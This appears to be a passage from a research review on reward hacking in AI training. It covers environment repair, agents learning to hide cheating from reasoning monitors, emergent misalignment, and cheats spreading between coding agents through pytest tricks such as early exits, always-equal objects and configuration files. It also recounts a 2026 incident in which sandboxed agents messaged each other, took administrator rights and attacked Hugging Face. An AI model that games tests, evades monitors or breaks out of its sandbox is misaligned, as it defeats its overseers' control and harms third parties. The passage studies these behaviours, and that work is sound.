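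In Lu and colleagues' own method, a program looks for evidence of a shortcut in how a passing solution runs, for example by running it again in a clean copy of the environment. The attempt keeps its reward. Meanwhile, a larger model proposes a repair to the environment, which takes effect only if

- the task description and the scored tests remain intact,
- the shortcut now fails, and
- known good solutions still pass.

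These conditions make false alarms less harmful than they would be with a penalty, which would take reward away from valid solutions. If the program flags a valid solution by mistake, a repair has to reject that solution and accept another valid one. When valid solutions behave alike on the tests, no repair can do both, so the environment stays unchanged.

The large gap between the remedies that worked and those that didn't is convincing, but repair's lead over the other successful remedies is less so. Lu and colleagues used one small model and apparently made only one training run per remedy. They had also designed the detection program around the kinds of weakness they planted, whereas real environments have weaknesses that nobody has listed.

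### Why penalising visible reasoning can backfire

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and these thoughts often reveal a plan to cheat. Penalising such thoughts may teach a model to hide its cheating, because it can regain the lost reward either by doing the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, and the second may be easier to learn. Lu and colleagues credit this warning to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025).

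In Lu and colleagues' results, the monitor that read the agent's reasoning as well as its code caught shortcuts at first, but after step 67 of training it detected fewer than 1% of them. The agent still cheated, but its explanations looked like ordinary engineering. The same monitor model remained effective when it saw only the code, with comments removed, because the agent's explanations could not mislead it. The Qwen Team's monitor likewise relies on a record of what the agent did.

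Training against a monitor indefinitely is unsafe even when the monitor judges actions. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. This happened with judge models and probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Monitors suppressed reward hacking better when they gave the agent more information to learn from, but agents also evaded these monitors more often. In two other settings, medical chat and biography writing, better-designed monitors in some cases reduced reward hacking to its level before training.

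A developer can instead leave the reasoning out of the reward and use it only to find problems. Training then doesn't directly teach the agent to manipulate its reasoning, so the reasoning remains a source of evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, warns that this evidence may still be fragile under other changes to training. METR is reassured that OpenAI didn't train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see. METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to hide it.

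## Does learning to exploit a reward change behaviour elsewhere?

An agent that cheats on its training tasks learns little from them. The damage would be greater if it also became more inclined to misbehave where nobody had rewarded cheating. Suppose training keeps reinforcing E, the rollout in the shop that copied the correct order from a file. The agent might learn only to look for such a file. It might learn to seek the score in general, and in an accounting system it would then edit whatever log the scorer reads. Or its standards of conduct might change, and it might start deceiving customers when no score is at stake.

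These possibilities predict different behaviour on new tasks.

| New situation | If it learned a trick | If it learned to seek the score | If its standards changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same exploit works | cheats | cheats | cheats |
| Only an unfamiliar exploit works | works honestly | looks for the exploit | probably looks for it |
| Misconduct earns no score | behaves as before | behaves as before | misbehaves more often |

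Researchers also need a comparison model that had the same training with the exploits closed, because reinforcement learning can change behaviour in other ways.

### Cheating on code and wider misconduct

The concern that training on one task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere comes from supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code and then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because the harmful behaviour is broader and worse than anything in the training examples.

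In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether cheating for reward has the same effect. They gave a model knowledge of several exploits, either by training it on synthetic documents describing them or by explaining them in the prompt. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked, and it learned to use them.

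The model also behaved worse on all of the researchers' tests of other misconduct. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work, although training had not rewarded any of this. The documents alone had not made the model misbehave, which suggests that the rewarded cheating was the cause. This is what one would expect if the model's standards had changed.

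*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Models were trained to imitate conversations in which an assistant gamed the way its work was scored, often on tasks unrelated to computers. They then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including some that were more realistic or allowed more serious exploits. Some of the models, but not all, also misbehaved in other ways. Because the researchers wrote the cheating into the examples, the experiment shows what models can learn from imitating cheating, but not whether reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour.

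### Results with other models

The wider misconduct has been hard to reproduce with open models. In 2026 runs with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, most models learned to cheat, but only some behaved worse elsewhere. Much of the increase in misconduct came from one test where the model could frame a colleague. The smallest Olmo model framed the colleague 65% of the time after one training run and 39% after another, but gave misaligned answers to general questions only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents about exploits increased misconduct before any cheating had earned a reward.

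In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 and the largest GPT-OSS model trained without the documents and discovered exploits on their own in varied programming environments. Both learned to cheat often. They also cheated more on some unfamiliar tasks, mainly when the task resembled their training or the scoring was obvious. But their misconduct stayed near zero on the tests from Anthropic's experiment, except on one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training. In new environments, they often gave up after trying one exploit. This looks more like a collection of tricks with a mild inclination to use them than a determined search for reward.

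Both models developed emergent misalignment after supervised training on bad examples, so neither is immune to it. The missing documents may explain the difference, if reading about "reward hacking" as a single kind of behaviour encourages a model to associate it with a malicious character. A model may also learn varied exploits separately, whereas it would learn a few simple ones as part of a general pattern. Or the training may have been too short. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

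The use of synthetic documents gives some weight to the objection that researchers induced the cheating they then studied. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also use such documents, and defend them as a stand-in for the facts about testing tools that a coding model could meet in ordinary training data. That is a reasonable defence of giving models the knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether the wording of the documents affects how far the misconduct spreads.

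### Giving permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. The last, called inoculation prompting, works even though the model still learns to cheat.

When a model earns reward by using an exploit that its prompt forbids, training reinforces disobedience along with the exploit. Developers can avoid this by allowing the exploit in the training prompt, which makes using it compatible with being a helpful assistant. They then remove the permission when they deploy the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method in its production training.

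Forbidding a model to cheat doesn't work well if training still rewards cheating. Hu and colleagues trained four small models under prompts that ranged from requesting exploits to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. When asked, one of the models could still identify the exploits as reward hacking, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

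The evidence that permission prevents wider misconduct is mixed. In the Olmo and GPT-OSS work, one small model was trained with different prompts, and it misbehaved most on two tests after training with prompts that permitted or requested cheating. In the experiment without documents, adding an emphatic ban partway through training reduced cheating only temporarily, but the models became no worse on the other tests. This suggests that disobeying a ban is not enough to make a model misbehave more widely.

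Telling a model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable can also leave misconduct that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on various kinds of bad examples under prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. An innocent prompt of similar form, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning, could trigger the misconduct.

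Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar effect. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions. Asking it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the code in training, raised the rate to 22.3%. The same request raised GPT-4.1's rate from at most about 2% to 31.2%. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem either.

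The researchers describe these supervised experiments as small and artificial, but argue that the results still matter because real training also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. Reinforcement learning differs in that the model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before answering, and both differences may help. When Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature in supervised training, the hidden misconduct generally became less common but did not disappear.

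Coding agents are mostly used on tasks that resemble their training, so misconduct limited to those tasks would still matter. This partly answers the objection that the tests in this line of research are too close to the training tasks, although such tests can't show that a model's behaviour has changed everywhere.

### When one agent learns from another

Agents increasingly work in teams, where one writes a plan and another writes or reviews the code. A cheat that one agent learned in training can therefore spread to agents that were never trained on the faulty reward. Hu and colleagues tested this on competitive programming problems, using 1,461 for training and 163 for testing.

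The reward came from pytest, a common testing tool whose tests a submission can pass without solving the task. It can end the test run early with an exit code that signals success, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that makes pytest report failures as passes. A stricter checker, which did not affect the reward, ran the solution without pytest. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained one of the three tricks, passed pytest and failed the stricter check.

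After 500 steps of GRPO, two of the trained models served as sources. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly used the configuration file, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly ended the run early. Other models then received ten of a source's passing programs, written for other problems, as examples to consult. In a separate test, these models followed the Qwen source's plans, and both planner and coder could revise their work after a failure. The table's first two columns give the percentage of programs that cheated, and the third gives the percentage of problems on which the coder cheated at least once.

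| Model receiving the work | Qwen source's code | Gemma source's code | Qwen source's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.0 | 0.2 | 40.9 |

Small source models thus led much stronger ones to cheat. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, the cheating rate was at most 1%. Source models trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost nothing through their code.

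The receiving models' parameters did not change, so this is imitation within a task. Some of the models may have copied the trick without recognising it. The configuration file, which looks like part of a project's test setup, spread much more than the early exit, which looks out of place in a solution. A correct program that contains a trick doesn't count as a cheat, so a model that solves most of the problems will have a low cheating rate even if it copies the trick.

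Measuring only first attempts also understates the problem. After consulting the Qwen source's code, GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first try, but it cheated in 24.9% of the cases where that try failed and it received the error messages.

Training had rewarded the source models only for code, yet they recommended the same tricks when asked to plan. They had therefore learned more than a fixed piece of text to output. This doesn't establish a general habit of seeking the score, because the tricks and the testing tool were unchanged.

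A cheat can also travel down a chain of agents after the source has left. Let $x_t$ be the share of cheats among the passing programs at step $t$, and suppose the next agent consults $k$ of them. If cheats are rare, the chance that one of the $k$ is a cheat is about $kx_t$. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that the agent then cheats successfully, and $u_0$ its success rate when it has seen no cheats. About $kx_t\theta_1$ of its attempts are cheats that pass, out of roughly $u_0$ that pass in total, so

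$$x_{t+1} \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x_t$$

With $k = 5$ and $\theta_1 = 0.1$, the share of cheats falls to 0.63 of its previous value at each step if the agent solves 80% of its tasks, so cheating dies out. If the agent solves only 25%, the share doubles at each step. Cheating should therefore spread most easily on hard tasks, where few honest solutions compete with it.

Hu and colleagues found that as Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed the early-exit trick along a chain on hard problems, the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. After a failed first attempt, Qwen3-235B adopted the trick in 16.1% of cases when the code came from the original Gemma source, and in 79.1% when it came from the sixth agent in the Gemini chain.

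Several models that assigned the team's tasks chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it, because they could see its record of passed tests. Asking the coding agents to review their own work reduced cheating in every model tested. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the program had passed pytest.

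### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model with reduced safeguards.

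METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by other means. The scorer made no such check, and submitting the calculated flag would have earned full marks.

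METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's technical report describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions. METR's explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents already had a way to produce the flags. However, METR's investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and instances of that model had taken part in the attack.

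The agents caused serious harm, but their behaviour looks more like a habit of seeking the score than a general wish to do harm. Their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the automated scorer, and METR found no case where they described these attempts as a way to fool people. Yet they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some also risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which a desire for their own score doesn't explain.

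Because the incident happened during an evaluation, it shows what the trained models would do, but not whether training rewards caused the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI did its own review of millions of attempts from training and evaluation. It found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that some of the cheating had earned reward.

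In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment that held the library, copied the answer and received the reward. In another task, an agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the page had no control for this. The agent gained full administrator rights over the system, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing of surrounding systems became more common during part of one training run.

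This is good evidence that training reinforced behaviour close to what the agents later did, but weaker evidence that these rewards caused the attack. OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the faulty rewards, and it names other causes, including impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in some cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether the misconduct can be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would address the cause.

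The role of impossible tasks is clearer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents turned to cheating when honest work was not succeeding, as GPT-5.5 did after a failed program.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This helps protect customers, but the results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the tendency may remain even if the rate is low under one set of instructions.
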